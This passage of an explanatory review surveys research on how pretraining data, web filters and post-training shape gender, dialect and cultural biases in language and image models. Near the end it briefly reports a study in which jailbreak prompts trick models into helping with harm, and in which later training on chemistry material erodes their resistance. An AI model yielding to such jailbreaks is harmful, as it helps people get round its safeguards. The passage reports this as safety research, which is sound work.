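The gender balance in the people's stories is close to that in children's books, but the models' stories have far fewer female animals. If the models had reproduced the books' balance, about a quarter of their gendered animals would have been female, roughly five times as many as there were. Inheritance from the books could explain why most of the animals are male and why cats are an exception, but it can't explain why so few are female.

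One possible reason is that the models drew on other text. The prompt never mentions children, and a talking bear could just as well come from a fable, a joke or a piece of fan fiction. That material may have quite a different balance of male and female animals than picture books do.

Alternatively, post-training may have exaggerated a preference that the models already had. Karouzos and colleagues found that post-training can make a model's answers much more alike. Suppose a base model favours "he" over "she" by 3 to 1, which gives a female share of 25%. If post-training narrows the model's output in the way a lower temperature does, it raises those odds to a power. Squaring them gives 9 to 1, or 10% female, and cubing them gives 27 to 1, or about 4%. The imbalance would grow even though nobody had trained the model to prefer male animals.

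The human figure is also less certain than it looks, because The Pudding recruited its own readers by email and on social media and offered them a chance to win free merchandise. Among those who stated their gender, 578 were women, 413 were men and 46 were non-binary. Readers of one data-journalism site may use "she" more or less often than other English speakers, so their agreement with the books could be partly a coincidence. But the choice of respondents probably can't explain a gap as large as the one between 25% and 5%.

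### Post-training or training data?

Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers trained the models to use neutral language to guard against gender bias. The researchers had chosen animal stories partly because they expected developers to have no safeguards for such stories. Both ideas could be right if the models learned to use neutral language from examples about people and then applied it to animals.

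Their main evidence is how much the models differ, even within the same company. GPT-5.1 made 65% of its animals male, compared with 40% for GPT-4o. But OpenAI may have changed the pretraining data as well as the post-training between the two models, and it has published neither.

Comparing finished models can't separate these causes. Suppose post-training lowers one model's female share from 25% to 5%, while another model is already at 5% after pretraining and stays there. Their stories would have the same gender balance, although post-training caused the shortage in the first model and pretraining data caused it in the second.

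Some evidence from stories about people seems to favour the post-training explanation. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) reports that ten models made 65% to more than 80% of the characters female in stories about workers. Training meant to counter stereotypes about jobs could cause this without changing stories about bears. Beguš (2023), in *Experimental narratives*, also found that stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about love between humans and artificial humans were more progressive about gender roles than stories people wrote from the same prompts.

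However, children's fiction also treats people and animals differently. Its human protagonists are about evenly split between male and female, while its animals are mostly male, so models could have learned some of the contrast from books. But children's fiction would not explain why women far outnumber men in the models' stories about workers.

Olmo allows a better test because its developers publish the training data and the intermediate versions of the model. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) ran such a test for occupations with an earlier Olmo model. For each of 220 occupations, they took up to 100,000 documents from the model's pretraining data and counted male and female words in the sentences that named the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male words.

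They then generated more than 3 million texts with three versions of the model. The base model slightly exaggerated the shortage of women. The version fine-tuned on example answers was more balanced, and the version that also had preference training over-represented women in most occupations. Both post-training datasets still leaned male, so counting their gendered words would not have predicted this shift toward women. Gadhia and colleagues found a similar mismatch in Olmo 3.

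A version of this test for animals could have three steps:

1. Search Olmo 3's pretraining data for passages in which a bear, a cat or another of the seven animals speaks, and count the pronouns for each animal.
2. Have the base model complete the story from *Neutrality Bites* several thousand times.
3. Repeat this with the version from each stage of post-training.

The story suits a base model because it is already an unfinished text. Thaler and colleagues had to give their base model incomplete statements and the later versions questions, which makes the results harder to compare. With the story, the prompts would differ only in the instruction to complete the line.

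If the base model used neutral language in about half the stories and the finished one in 85%, post-training would have caused the increase. If the base model was already at 85%, the cause would have to be the pretraining data or how the model learned from it. Researchers would also need to compare the female share among gendered stories at each stage, since post-training could make the stories more neutral without changing the balance between "he" and "she". The result would apply to Olmo 3, whose female share is already close to the human one, and might not hold for GPT-5.1 or Gemini.

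### One plot for 236 countries

Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, found a similar mix of familiar associations and an unusually narrow result in stories with different cultural settings. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini the prompt "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", changing the nationality to cover 236 countries, and generated 50 stories for each country, 11,800 in all. They counted words across the whole collection, then closely read the Norwegian, American, Palestinian and Israeli stories and sampled those from many other countries.

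The details varied by nationality. Norwegian stories had fjords and heroines called Freya or Astrid, and Palestinian ones nearly always had an olive tree. But the plot was much the same everywhere. Somebody lives in or returns to a small town, finds that the community has lost touch with its traditions, and solves the problem by organising a festival or a similar event. Twenty of the 50 Norwegian stories had the same title, "The Whispering Pines".

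This is not a typical Norwegian plot. In the country's best-known folktales, a poor boy leaves home, outwits his opponents and wins a princess and half the kingdom. Rettberg and Wigers see a closer match in the Hallmark Channel's American television films. They cite a *New York Times* analysis in which 40% of 424 Hallmark films had a heroine who returns to her home town. But Hallmark films are romances, and the generated stories contain almost no romance, so the films can't fully explain the plot.

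Rettberg and Wigers also consider alignment training, which discourages violent or hateful text and might remove serious conflict from stories. They could not separate its effect from that of the training data, because OpenAI has published little about either. The prompt may have contributed too. When they left out the word "potential", the model usually wrote in the country's language instead of English. Asking for a "Norwegian story" may also produce national clichés that asking for a story set in an Oslo flat would not.

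### Stories for sons and daughters

All six models in the animal study date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with newer ones. In the closest recent work, *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models for short bedtime stories for a son or a daughter, changing only the child's gender within each pair of prompts. They also varied the storyteller and the family's country of origin across pairs, which gave them 62,873 usable stories.

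Counts based on published word lists showed that words related to agency (independence and achievement) were 8.5% more common in stories for sons, words for assertiveness were 18.9% more common, and words related to communion (warmth and closeness to others) were 6.7% less common. The balance between agency and communion differed in the same direction in all 15 models with enough stories to compare, although for one of them the difference was too small to be certain.

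The models therefore adjusted their stories to the gender of the intended audience, somewhat as Japanese publishers do with separate magazines for boys and girls. The differences were modest, and more than 98% of the stories for either child contained both kinds of word. Muthukumarana and colleagues counted words about all the characters together and did not record the main character's gender. If the models gave sons more stories about boys, that could explain some of the difference in wording.

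## Web pages and their authors: what text filters keep

Novels and children's stories are a small part of a language model's pretraining data, and much of the rest comes from web pages. Developers discard most of the pages they scrape, using filters that score the text without information about its author. These filters can still remove some people's writing more often than others', because people in different jobs and places write about different things in different ways.

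### Websites that describe their owners

Scraped pages rarely record who wrote them. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) got round this in *AboutMe* by finding websites whose owners describe themselves. They searched 24 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023 for page addresses containing "about", "about-me", "about-us" or "bio", and paired each of these pages with a random page from the same site. They used the about page to learn who the owner was and ran the filters on the random page. They ended up with 10.3 million English-language sites.

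From each about page they tried to extract four things:

- The topic. A program sorted the pages into 50 groups by their vocabulary.
- Whether the owner was a person or an organisation. Addresses with "about-me" or "about-us" settled this, and for the rest a classifier looked at pronouns and personal names. About three quarters of the owners were organisations.
- The person's role. A language model trained on hand-labelled sentences picked out statements such as "I am a designer and a mother". It found at least one role for 78% of the individuals.
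- The location. Another program looked for place names and chose the country mentioned most often. It found one for 63% of the sites, and a manual check suggested that about 91% of these were right.

Lucy and colleagues then rebuilt ten filters that developers had used for well-known models. Five score how closely a page resembles a reference such as Wikipedia, four detect whether it is in English, and one is the set of rules used for Gopher, a DeepMind language model. The Gopher rules reject a page if, for example, it has fewer than 50 words, contains a lot of repeated text, or lacks common English words such as "the" and "of". These rules removed about 28% of the pages.

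| | Removed least often | Removed most often |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Law, 19%; personal blogs, 19% | Fashion, 47%; furniture and jewellery, 42% |
| Role | Counsellor, 16%; hypnotherapist, 16% | Jewellery designer, 42%; production designer, 40% |
| Region | Northern Europe, 26%; Central Asia, 26% | Eastern Asia, 31%; Southern Asia, 30% |
| Kind of owner | Individuals, 25.9% | Organisations, 28.3% |

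Topic and occupation affected what the filters kept far more than region did. Nearly every filter favoured individuals over organisations, even within a single topic. Lucy and colleagues had expected the reverse, since organisations can afford editors.

The most typical words in the fashion group are "fashion", "women" and "brand", but the women are probably mostly customers, so the removal of these pages is weak evidence that the rules remove women's writing. A third of the pages in this group failed the rule on length. When Lucy and colleagues read pages from heavily filtered groups, many were product lists that had probably relied on pictures. Illustrators and jewellery designers may also lose pages because a portfolio needs few words.

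### How far the filters disagree

Most of the other filters give each page a score instead of a yes-or-no decision, so Lucy and colleagues tried two cut-offs. One kept only the highest-scoring 10% of pages, and the other removed only the lowest-scoring 10%. If topic and role made no difference, every figure in this table would be about 10%.

| What the filter looks for | Topic kept most | Topic removed most | Role kept most | Role removed most |
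|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | News, 27% | Homes, 21% | Correspondent, 38% | Home inspector, 33% |
| Resemblance to pages linked from Reddit | News, 32% | Property sales, 20% | Game developer, 43% | Home inspector, 31% |
| Resemblance to pages that Wikipedia cites | News, 28% | Personal blogs, 21% | Correspondent, 32% | Quilter, 25% |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | Research, 26% | Cleaning and repairs, 22% | Laureate, 35% | Wedding planner, 21% |
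| Predictability to a model trained on Wikipedia | Law, 24% | Fashion, 24% | Law clerk, 30% | Jewellery designer, 17% |
| English (the fastText detector) | Personal blogs, 22% | Fashion, 21% | Christian, 32% | Lighting designer, 19% |

The four "resemblance" filters have the same design and learned from the same examples of ordinary web pages. Only their examples of good text differ, which is why one favours game developers and another favours laureates. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were men and 59% were between 18 and 29, which may help explain the preference for game developers. That preference would reflect the taste of the people who posted and voted on links, and it doesn't show that young men wrote the surviving pages.

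A filter's method affects what it keeps, as does the reference text it uses. Two of the filters use only Wikipedia as their model of good text, yet their rankings of the 50 topics had a correlation of only 0.38. The predictability filter had a much higher correlation with the fastText detector, at 0.86. A developer's choice of filter can greatly affect how many pages from a particular group are removed. The Gopher rules removed 22% of pages from cleaning and repair firms, less than average, while the filter for resemblance to Wikipedia removed these firms' pages at more than twice the average rate.

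Pages by people in less prestigious occupations also tended to score lower on all five reference-based filters, though only weakly. Lucy and colleagues did not record gender or race, because few people state them on such pages, but some roles hint at gender. The Wikipedia filter removed 20% of the pages by people who called themselves "momma", twice the average, while the fastText detector put 29% of the pages by people who called themselves "mummy" in its top tenth. Without the same figures for fathers, it is unclear whether either filter treats men and women differently.

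Region had a larger effect on the English detectors. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. This is partly because 29% of the Eastern Asian sites were in a low-scoring group about manufacturing and equipment, but Asian pages still had the lowest scores after an adjustment for topic. Some of these pages were bilingual, and others were in English but contained many local names, which the detectors misclassified as another language.

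### Who has no about page

This dataset leaves out people who write only on Reddit, in comment sections or on Wikipedia, because a large platform's about page describes the organization that runs it. It also leaves out website owners who never describe themselves. Lucy and colleagues started with pages that fastText classified as more likely English than not, so the writers whose pages language detectors most often misclassify may have been excluded before the test began.

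The owner of a site, particularly a newspaper or a company, may not have written the page that went through the filters. Each site contributed one page, whatever the site's size, so the removal rates describe websites better than they describe the total amount of text. Developers apply several filters in a row, but Lucy and colleagues tested each one separately.

### School newspapers and a list of banned words

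Two earlier audits had less direct information about authors. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter OpenAI described for GPT-3, its 2020 language model (the filter in the first row of the table above). They applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools, then used census data to compare the average scores of 968 schools.

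The score is the probability, from 0 to 100%, that the filter assigns to a text being of high quality. It rose by about one percentage point for each of the following:

- 14 points more of the county's population living in urban areas
- 17 points more of the local adults having a degree
- house prices twice as high
- four times as many pupils

Each effect is small, but they add up. The expected gap between a school in a wholly urban county and one in a wholly rural county is about 12 points if the urban school also has four times as many pupils, local house prices four times as high and a local share of graduates 40 percentage points higher. Even so, the school and neighbourhood characteristics explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

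An article's subject could matter more. Opinion pieces entirely about Donald Trump and the election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. The comparison between schools did not adjust for subject, so part of the urban advantage may come from what the pupils chose to write about. A high score also did not mean that a text was good by other standards. The filter gave similar scores to reliable and unreliable news sites, and it rated Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays below amateur fiction from BookCorpus.

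Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined a cruder filter used to build C4, a corpus made from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. It dropped every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words, such as "sex". The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. The filter removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, and only 31% of the removed pages that Dodge and colleagues sampled fell into groups with largely sexual content.

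A classifier trained on tweets and census data labelled the pages by dialect of English. The list removed 42% of the pages labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned English.

Those labels are unreliable. For *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers to check C4 texts the same classifier had labelled African American English. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts the classifier was least sure of, but in only 23% of those it was surest of. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or rappers' names, so the 42% may partly measure how often the list removed such pages. Even when a text did contain features of the dialect, the speakers often doubted that a native speaker had written it, and some of these texts came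 from companies' social media accounts.

The list also explains only a little of the dialect's scarcity. By the classifier's count, African American English makes up 0.07% of C4's pages and would make up only 0.11% without the list. The rest of the scarcity has other causes, such as which pages Common Crawl collects and how people write on them.

Dodge and colleagues also found that pages mentioning sexual orientation were especially likely to contain a listed word. That result concerns the people a page describes, who may not have written it.

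### Filters that imitate a language model's judgement

Many recent corpora use classifiers that learned from another model's ratings. For FineWeb-Edu, which Hugging Face released in 2024, the language model Llama 3 rated 450,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a smaller model learned to imitate those ratings. Keeping only pages that score at least 3 removes about 92% of the text, according to *EngGPT2* (2026), whose developers used the filtered text to train a new model. Another popular corpus, DCLM, uses a classifier that learned from example instructions and answers and from highly rated posts on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations (*SmolLM2*, 2025). Prompts to language models now play part of the role that Wikipedia's editors played in older filters, although Reddit's voters still have some influence.

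Newer filters favour different authors from older ones. Several older filters favoured news, whereas *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) reports that FineWeb-Edu reduces the share of news and fiction sites and increases that of reference and science sites such as Britannica and Phys.org. DCLM increases the share of question-and-answer sites. *Organize the Web* (2025) tested how much of FineWeb-Edu's benefit comes from changing the mix of topics and formats, by picking pages at random in the same mix that its classifier would have chosen. This achieved 84% of the filter's average improvement on benchmarks, so the filter's apparent selection for quality is largely a selection of topic and format.

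Writing style affects the scores too. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing their information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% of the pages went from failing to passing. Authors who know how to write like an encyclopedia therefore have a small advantage over others with the same facts.

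Some developers now do this rewriting themselves. About 30% of Nemotron-CC, a corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens, is text that a model produced by rephrasing web pages (*GneissWeb*, 2025). As with machine-written image captions, rephrasing may preserve the maker's information but not the wording. Site owners now also influence what is collected, by blocking crawlers. More than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu text collected before 2024 comes from sites that had blocked Common Crawl by August 2025, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025).

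Deas and colleagues came closest to repeating the older audits on newer data. They found that African American English made up about 0.03% of the pages in FineWeb, the corpus from which FineWeb-Edu comes, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a thirtyfold drop. Of the 16 filters they tested, 13 gave lower scores to African American English than to White-aligned English. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia, a formal source, as their example of good text. Both results depend on the unreliable dialect classifier, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

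Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested C4's word list and three other filters for harmful text on a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the word list flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. Like Dodge and colleagues' result on sexual orientation, these figures concern people mentioned in the text.

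Nobody seems to have repeated *AboutMe* or the school newspaper study with the newer educational classifiers. Doing so should be feasible, because Lucy and colleagues released their dataset and the FineWeb-Edu classifier is public. Correspondents might well lose the advantage they had under older filters, given how that classifier scores news sites.

### American English, from web page to answer

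Counting which pages survive filtering doesn't show whether a model's output changes. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) traced one trait, the choice between American and British English, through to the output. They compiled 1,813 pairs of equivalent forms, such as "color" and "colour", and looked for a preference at each stage of model development.

| Stage | Measure | Result |
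|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | American share of spellings in six corpora | 73–87% |
| Pretraining data | American share of vocabulary in six corpora | 61–75% |
| Post-training data | American share of all forms in 21 datasets | 65–90% |
| Splitting words into tokens | Extra tokens for British vocabulary | 13–19% |
| Predicting text | Models that found the British version of a sentence less probable | 10 of 10 |
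| Answering in "English" | Answers classified as American | 66–79% |
| Answering in "British English" | Answers classified as American | 30–70% |

BookCorpus had the highest share of American spellings and Wikipedia the lowest. Spelling doesn't establish where an author lives, since people in many countries write American English. Dodge and colleagues found that 51% of the pages they sampled from C4 were hosted in the United States, and that India hosted only 3.4% as many. Hosting location is also only a rough guide to where authors live, since websites often use servers abroad.

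To classify the answers as American or British, Nayeem and Rafiei used a program that compares how often short phrases occur in American and British books. It classified 93% of a set of news passages correctly, though a 50-word answer gives it less evidence. By the same measure, 72–80% of the text in the six corpora is American, almost the same as the share of American answers. The models therefore seem to have roughly reproduced the balance in web text, although the six corpora are only a stand-in for their actual training data. By contrast, the models that wrote about talking animals made far fewer of them female than children's books do.

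The contribution of each stage is harder to determine. All six corpora had already been through some selection, so the counts don't show whether filters made American English more common or simply passed on what was there. The difference in tokens probably also comes from the data, because developers usually build a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, from frequent sequences of letters. It can also spread from one company to another. StableLM 2, from a British company, splits every word in the test exactly as GPT-4 does. But the difference in tokens can't be the whole explanation, since the models assigned lower probabilities to British sentences even when both versions had the same number of tokens.

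Post-training may strengthen the preference. In all five model families that Nayeem and Rafiei compared, the gap in probability was larger after post-training than before. They caution that this doesn't prove post-training caused the increase.

When the researchers asked for British English, the share of American answers to informal questions fell from 69% to 30% for Llama 3.3, but only from 73% to 67% for StableLM 2. The three models that changed least were also the smallest, so they may be worse at following such an instruction. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may follow it better. Llama 3.3 had learned a good deal of British English even though British English was the minority in its training data, but it used much less of it when the prompt asked only for "English".

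## Experiments that change the training mixture

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing a finished model with data it may have learned from, as in the match between LAION-400M and Stable Diffusion. A more direct test is to change the training data, train again and measure the difference, as Roland and So did when they trained BERT with and without novels. This works only if everything else stays the same, and several things changed at once in the repair of Illustrious's missing male doctor.

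### Why equal numbers are not enough

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained more than 150 models, nearly all of them versions of CLIP, to test what happens when developers rebalance image data. They wanted to correct both representation (how often men and women appear) and association (how strongly each gender appears with an occupation). Invented counts show why correcting representation can leave association untouched:

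| Dataset | Women | Female nurses | Men | Male nurses | Nurses among women and among men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 800 | 80 | 1,200 | 12 | 10% and 1% |
| After removing 400 men at random | 800 | 80 | 800 | 8 | 10% and 1% |
| After also removing 72 female nurses and 72 men who aren't nurses | 728 | 8 | 728 | 8 | 1.1% and 1.1% |

Removing men at random makes the numbers of men and women equal, but women are still ten times as likely as men to be nurses. Women's share of the nurses rises from 87% to 91% because four of the removed men were nurses. Breaking the association requires choosing which pictures to remove by gender and occupation together, which discards many pictures when one combination is rare. Only 16 of the original 92 nurses remain, because deleting pictures can't create more male nurses.

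Alabdulmohsin and colleagues automated this with an algorithm called M4. It gives each image–text pair a weight q between 0 and 1, which is the probability of keeping the pair, and looks for weights that meet two conditions:

average of q × (s − π) ≈ 0

average of q × (s − π) × y ≈ 0

Here s is 1 if the pair shows a woman and 0 if it doesn't, π is the target share of women, and y is 1 if the pair shows a given occupation. The first condition corrects representation and the second corrects association. If π is 0.5, each woman in the table counts as +0.5 and each man as −0.5. After the random removal, the 800 women and 800 men cancel out, which meets the first condition. The nurses don't meet the second condition, because 80 women and 8 men leave a surplus of 36.

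In the real data, the algorithm could meet its conditions while keeping 90% of the pairs. The researchers made one dataset that balanced only gender and occupations, and another that also removed the link between gender and 42 "proxies". The proxies are mostly objects, such as briefcases and tools, that might connect a gender to a job indirectly, as cockpits may connect men to flying.

Both datasets reduced both kinds of bias. Adding the proxies improved representation further but made the correction of occupational associations less effective, probably because the algorithm couldn't satisfy so many conditions at once.

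### How long a correction lasts

To test whether timing matters, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained some models on one version of the data, then switched to the other after either 10% or 90% of the billion training pairs.

They tested representation by measuring whether the model tended to match 8,000 varied photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, with "man" or "woman". A model should favour neither when a picture gives no evidence of gender. The dataset used last in training strongly affected the result, even when it made up only 10% of training. A short final stage on balanced data was therefore effective as a correction, but a short return to the original data could largely undo much longer training on balanced data.

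The model's association between gender and occupation changed more slowly. The researchers measured it by comparing how strongly the model matched pictures of men and pictures of women with the names of occupations. The difference between men and women depended on how much of the training used balanced data, regardless of whether that data came first or last. The researchers therefore recommend using balanced data from the start.

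If image generators behave the same way, fine-tuning could quickly change how many women a model draws but leave most of its associations between women and particular jobs unchanged. This is a guess, because Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested only models that match images with text.

### The effect on accuracy

Balancing made the CLIP models better at classifying images but worse at retrieval, which means finding the right caption for a picture or the reverse. This seems to have happened because the balanced data had fewer pictures of people. A detector found about 25% fewer adults in it. ImageNet's classification test contains few people, whereas about 40% of the images in COCO, one of the retrieval tests, have captions that mention them. When the researchers removed pictures of people at random, without balancing, classification again improved and retrieval again got worse.

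The drawback disappeared in a later comparison. The researchers trained SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP, on ten billion pairs after discarding those whose text matched the image poorly. Balancing then improved all six accuracy measures they reported, by 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points. They changed the model, the filtering and the length of training together, so it isn't clear which change removed the drawback.

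The balanced SigLIP model was still biased. It was shown one random picture of a man and one of a woman, and had to choose which showed a person with a particular occupation. For the most biased occupation, the gap between how often it chose each gender fell from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points on one set of faces, which means it still chose one gender about 65% of the time. Removing the measured association from the data removed less than a quarter of this gap in the model. Unlisted proxies and errors in the automatic labels for gender and occupation may account for some of the rest.

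### Training on one kind of writing

Outsiders rarely know a language model's training mixture well enough to alter it. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward*, checked the documentation of 41 model releases and found that only three adequately described how much of the pretraining data came from each domain. Researchers therefore train small models on their own mixtures.

Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, used a classifier to sort web pages by register, the kind of writing used in a given situation, such as news, instructions or song lyrics. They trained a separate model for each of 12 kinds of writing and each of five mixtures. All the models had the same design and 1.71 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and were trained on up to 100 billion tokens. They gave the models nine standard multiple-choice tests.

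The model trained on instructions was good at physical reasoning and at choosing the right ending for a passage, but poor at general knowledge. Training on narrative helped with questions about social situations but hardly at all with difficult science questions. News produced one of the weakest models overall, and opinion, which includes reviews, opinion blogs and sermons, produced the fourth best. A model trained on a sample of the whole web beat nearly all the models trained on one kind of writing, but the models trained on the five mixtures all beat it. The two best mixtures combined instructions, descriptions and opinion, and one of them also included narrative.

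The result for news was poor even though several of the older web filters that Lucy and colleagues rebuilt favoured news pages. Text that a filter rates as good writing can do little to improve a model's test scores.

Myntti and colleagues tested only the models' abilities. The narrative model did well at working out whom a pronoun refers to, but they didn't measure how often it writes "she" or what its female characters do. The choice of tests also affects which kinds of writing look valuable. For example, the lyrics model did badly, but none of the tests involved writing a song.

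### Age, filters and sources

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each and measured the models' ability and how often they produced toxic text.

They also tested how the age of training data affects a model's ability. They trained models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022, fine-tuned each one on tasks from particular years, and tested it on material from various years. Each year of mismatch between the pretraining data and the test lowered scores by an average of 0.4 points, even when the fine-tuning data came from the same year as the test. Newer data weren't always better, since the 2022 model did worse than older ones on material from the Obama years.

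A quality filter that favoured pages resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites improved question answering, even though it left less text to train on. It also made the models produce more toxic text. A toxicity filter reduced toxic output but made the models worse at recognising toxic text and at answering most kinds of questions.

Longpre and colleagues used Google's Perspective API both to filter toxic text out of the training data and to grade the models' output. The API's developers trained it on people's judgements of online comments, so the same raters influenced both the selection and the grading, as with the LAION aesthetics predictor.

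They also removed one source at a time from the Pile, a public collection of 22 sources. The table shows four of the nine groups they removed, with changes relative to a model trained on the full collection.

| Source removed | Share of the data | Question answering (ability) | Toxic output (content) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8% | −2.1% |
| Books | 7% | −2.7% | −6.2% |
| OpenWeb (pages linked from Reddit) | 7% | −1.4% | −5.2% |
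| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3% | +4.2% |

Books had the largest effect on toxic output despite their small share of the data. They contained more profanity and sexual content than the other sources, although the quality filter scored them highly. The 6.2% figure is an average over three tests, and most of it comes from the one that used prompts about gender, race and religion. On that test, the share of toxic continuations fell from 4.6% to 4.0%, each with an uncertainty of 0.7 to 0.8 points. Chance could explain the difference, particularly since Longpre and colleagues trained only one model per mixture.

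### What survives identical post-training

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested whether post-training overrides what a model learned earlier. They gave models different pretraining data and then identical post-training. They wrote a "constitution", a list of values for an AI assistant to follow, and had another language model add first-person comments based on it to about 10% of the pretraining documents. The comments averaged 53 tokens and increased the training text by only 0.55%.

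Their larger models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. One version trained on the comments throughout pretraining, another trained on the same comments only near the end, and a third never trained on them. A fourth trained on data without the harmful documents.

After post-training, the researchers gave the models moral dilemmas, such as whether to report faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug. The model that had seen the comments from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the other three ranked learning and creativity highest. The early-comment model also chose the risky option less often than the late-comment model (by 19 percentage points) and the model that saw no comments (by 18 points). Removing harmful documents didn't change the model's priorities the way adding the early comments did.

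The early comments' advantage on the dilemmas depended on post-training answers that had the same style and values as the comments. When Minder and colleagues used ordinary answers to the same prompts instead, the advantage largely disappeared. Early data can therefore change a model in ways that have little visible effect until later training builds on them. A combination of pretraining and post-training could also explain why so many of the talking animals were male.

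Another test gives clearer evidence that the effect of the early comments survives later training. The researchers removed every post-training example that cited certain articles of the constitution. The early-comment model still cited those articles at 21% of its usual rate, while the model trained without comments never did. Further training on chemistry material weakened the values of all the models, but the values of those that had seen the comments from the start remained stronger.

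Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into helping with something harmful) followed a different pattern. Comments near the end of pretraining increased it at least as much as early ones did, and the chemistry training removed much of it in every model. Adding back some of the earlier safety examples, equal in number to 5% of the chemistry examples, restored the resistance.

Timing therefore mattered more for values here than for association in CLIP, where the amount of balanced data mattered but its position in training did not. The two experiments differ in nearly every other respect, so neither establishes a general rule. Minder and colleagues also measured values from the probabilities the models gave to fixed options, not from text the models wrote freely. The advantage on dilemmas was much smaller, at 2 to 4 points, in models with 1.7 billion parameters trained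 on 100 billion tokens. It may keep growing with scale, but two sizes are too few to predict the effect in a commercial model.

The starting model can also change the effect of new data. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025) reports that after fine-tuning on books, Llama 3 70B mentioned Christianity and Islam less often, while Gemini mentioned them more often. The researchers attribute the models' biases mainly to the fine-tuning data, but these opposite shifts suggest that a model's earlier training matters too.

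### Changing who writes or who rates

None of these experiments varies the age or gender of the people behind the data. Few experiments do, and the two recent ones that come closest involve fine-tuning.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber et al., 2026) tested OpinionGPT, a language model with 11 adapters like those on CivitAI. Each adapter was trained on Reddit forums where a particular group, such as women, men, older people or Germans, answers questions. The researchers gave ten of the adapters 193 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and compared the answers with those of real people in each group.

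The adapters came closer to the groups' answers than a model that was only told to answer as a member of the group. They were slightly worse at reproducing which opinions go together, though neither method reproduced this well. The group that wrote the training data thus seems to affect a model's opinions, but the forums also differ in the questions people ask there. A forum's name is also better evidence of who was invited to answer than of who answered.

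Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, varied the raters instead. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's answers to gender-related prompts from a shared pool. They then fine-tuned seven models on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, and did the same for liberals and conservatives, and for White and Black raters.

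Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Training on women's ratings improved the models' toxicity results by 3.4 percentage points more than training on men's. This kind of comparison is missing for Danbooru's voters and the LAION predictor's raters, though this one concerns the toxicity of text rather than the beauty of images. Gender was also a poor guide to an individual rater's view. Agreement was only 0.38 among women and the same among men, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

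The researchers' method of combining the ratings also affected the results. Keeping every rating, including conflicting ones, reduced toxicity about 53% more than using only the majority rating. Two developers with the same raters could therefore get quite different models.

### An experiment with boys' and girls' comics

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies the intended audience of the training material and holds everything else constant. Japanese comics would suit such an experiment because they appear in magazines with a stated audience. A team could fine-tune one copy of an image generator on boys' comics and another on girls' comics, then give both the same prompts.

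The two sets should have equal numbers of pictures from equal numbers of series, say 60 each, matched by decade and genre. One program should caption all the pictures without naming the magazine. The captions should also mention gender equally often in both sets, since Seshadri and colleagues showed that the effects of uneven captions can be mistaken for bias in the model.

Some prompts should leave gender open, such as "a student reading" or "a doctor at work". Others should specify it, to test whether the models draw men and women with different clothes, poses or apparent ages. The people judging the pictures shouldn't know which model made them. With 1,000 usable pictures from each model, chance would typically shift the difference between the models' shares of women by about 2 percentage points.

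The choice of series is a larger source of error than the number of generated pictures. Two models trained on different boys' comics would also differ somewhat, so the team should train several models per category, each on a different selection of series. A difference between the boys' and girls' models would count as an effect of the category only if it clearly exceeded the differences among models within each category.

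The team would then need to separate the intended audience from the depicted people. It could count the characters in both sets, resample the pictures so that women make up half of each, and train again. These invented results show how that might look:

| Share of women | Boys' comics | Girls' comics |
|---|---|---|
| In the original training pictures | 35% | 60% |
| Drawn by the models | 32% | 65% |
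| Drawn after resampling, if only the number of women matters | 50% | 50% |
| Drawn after resampling, if other features matter too | 42% | 57% |

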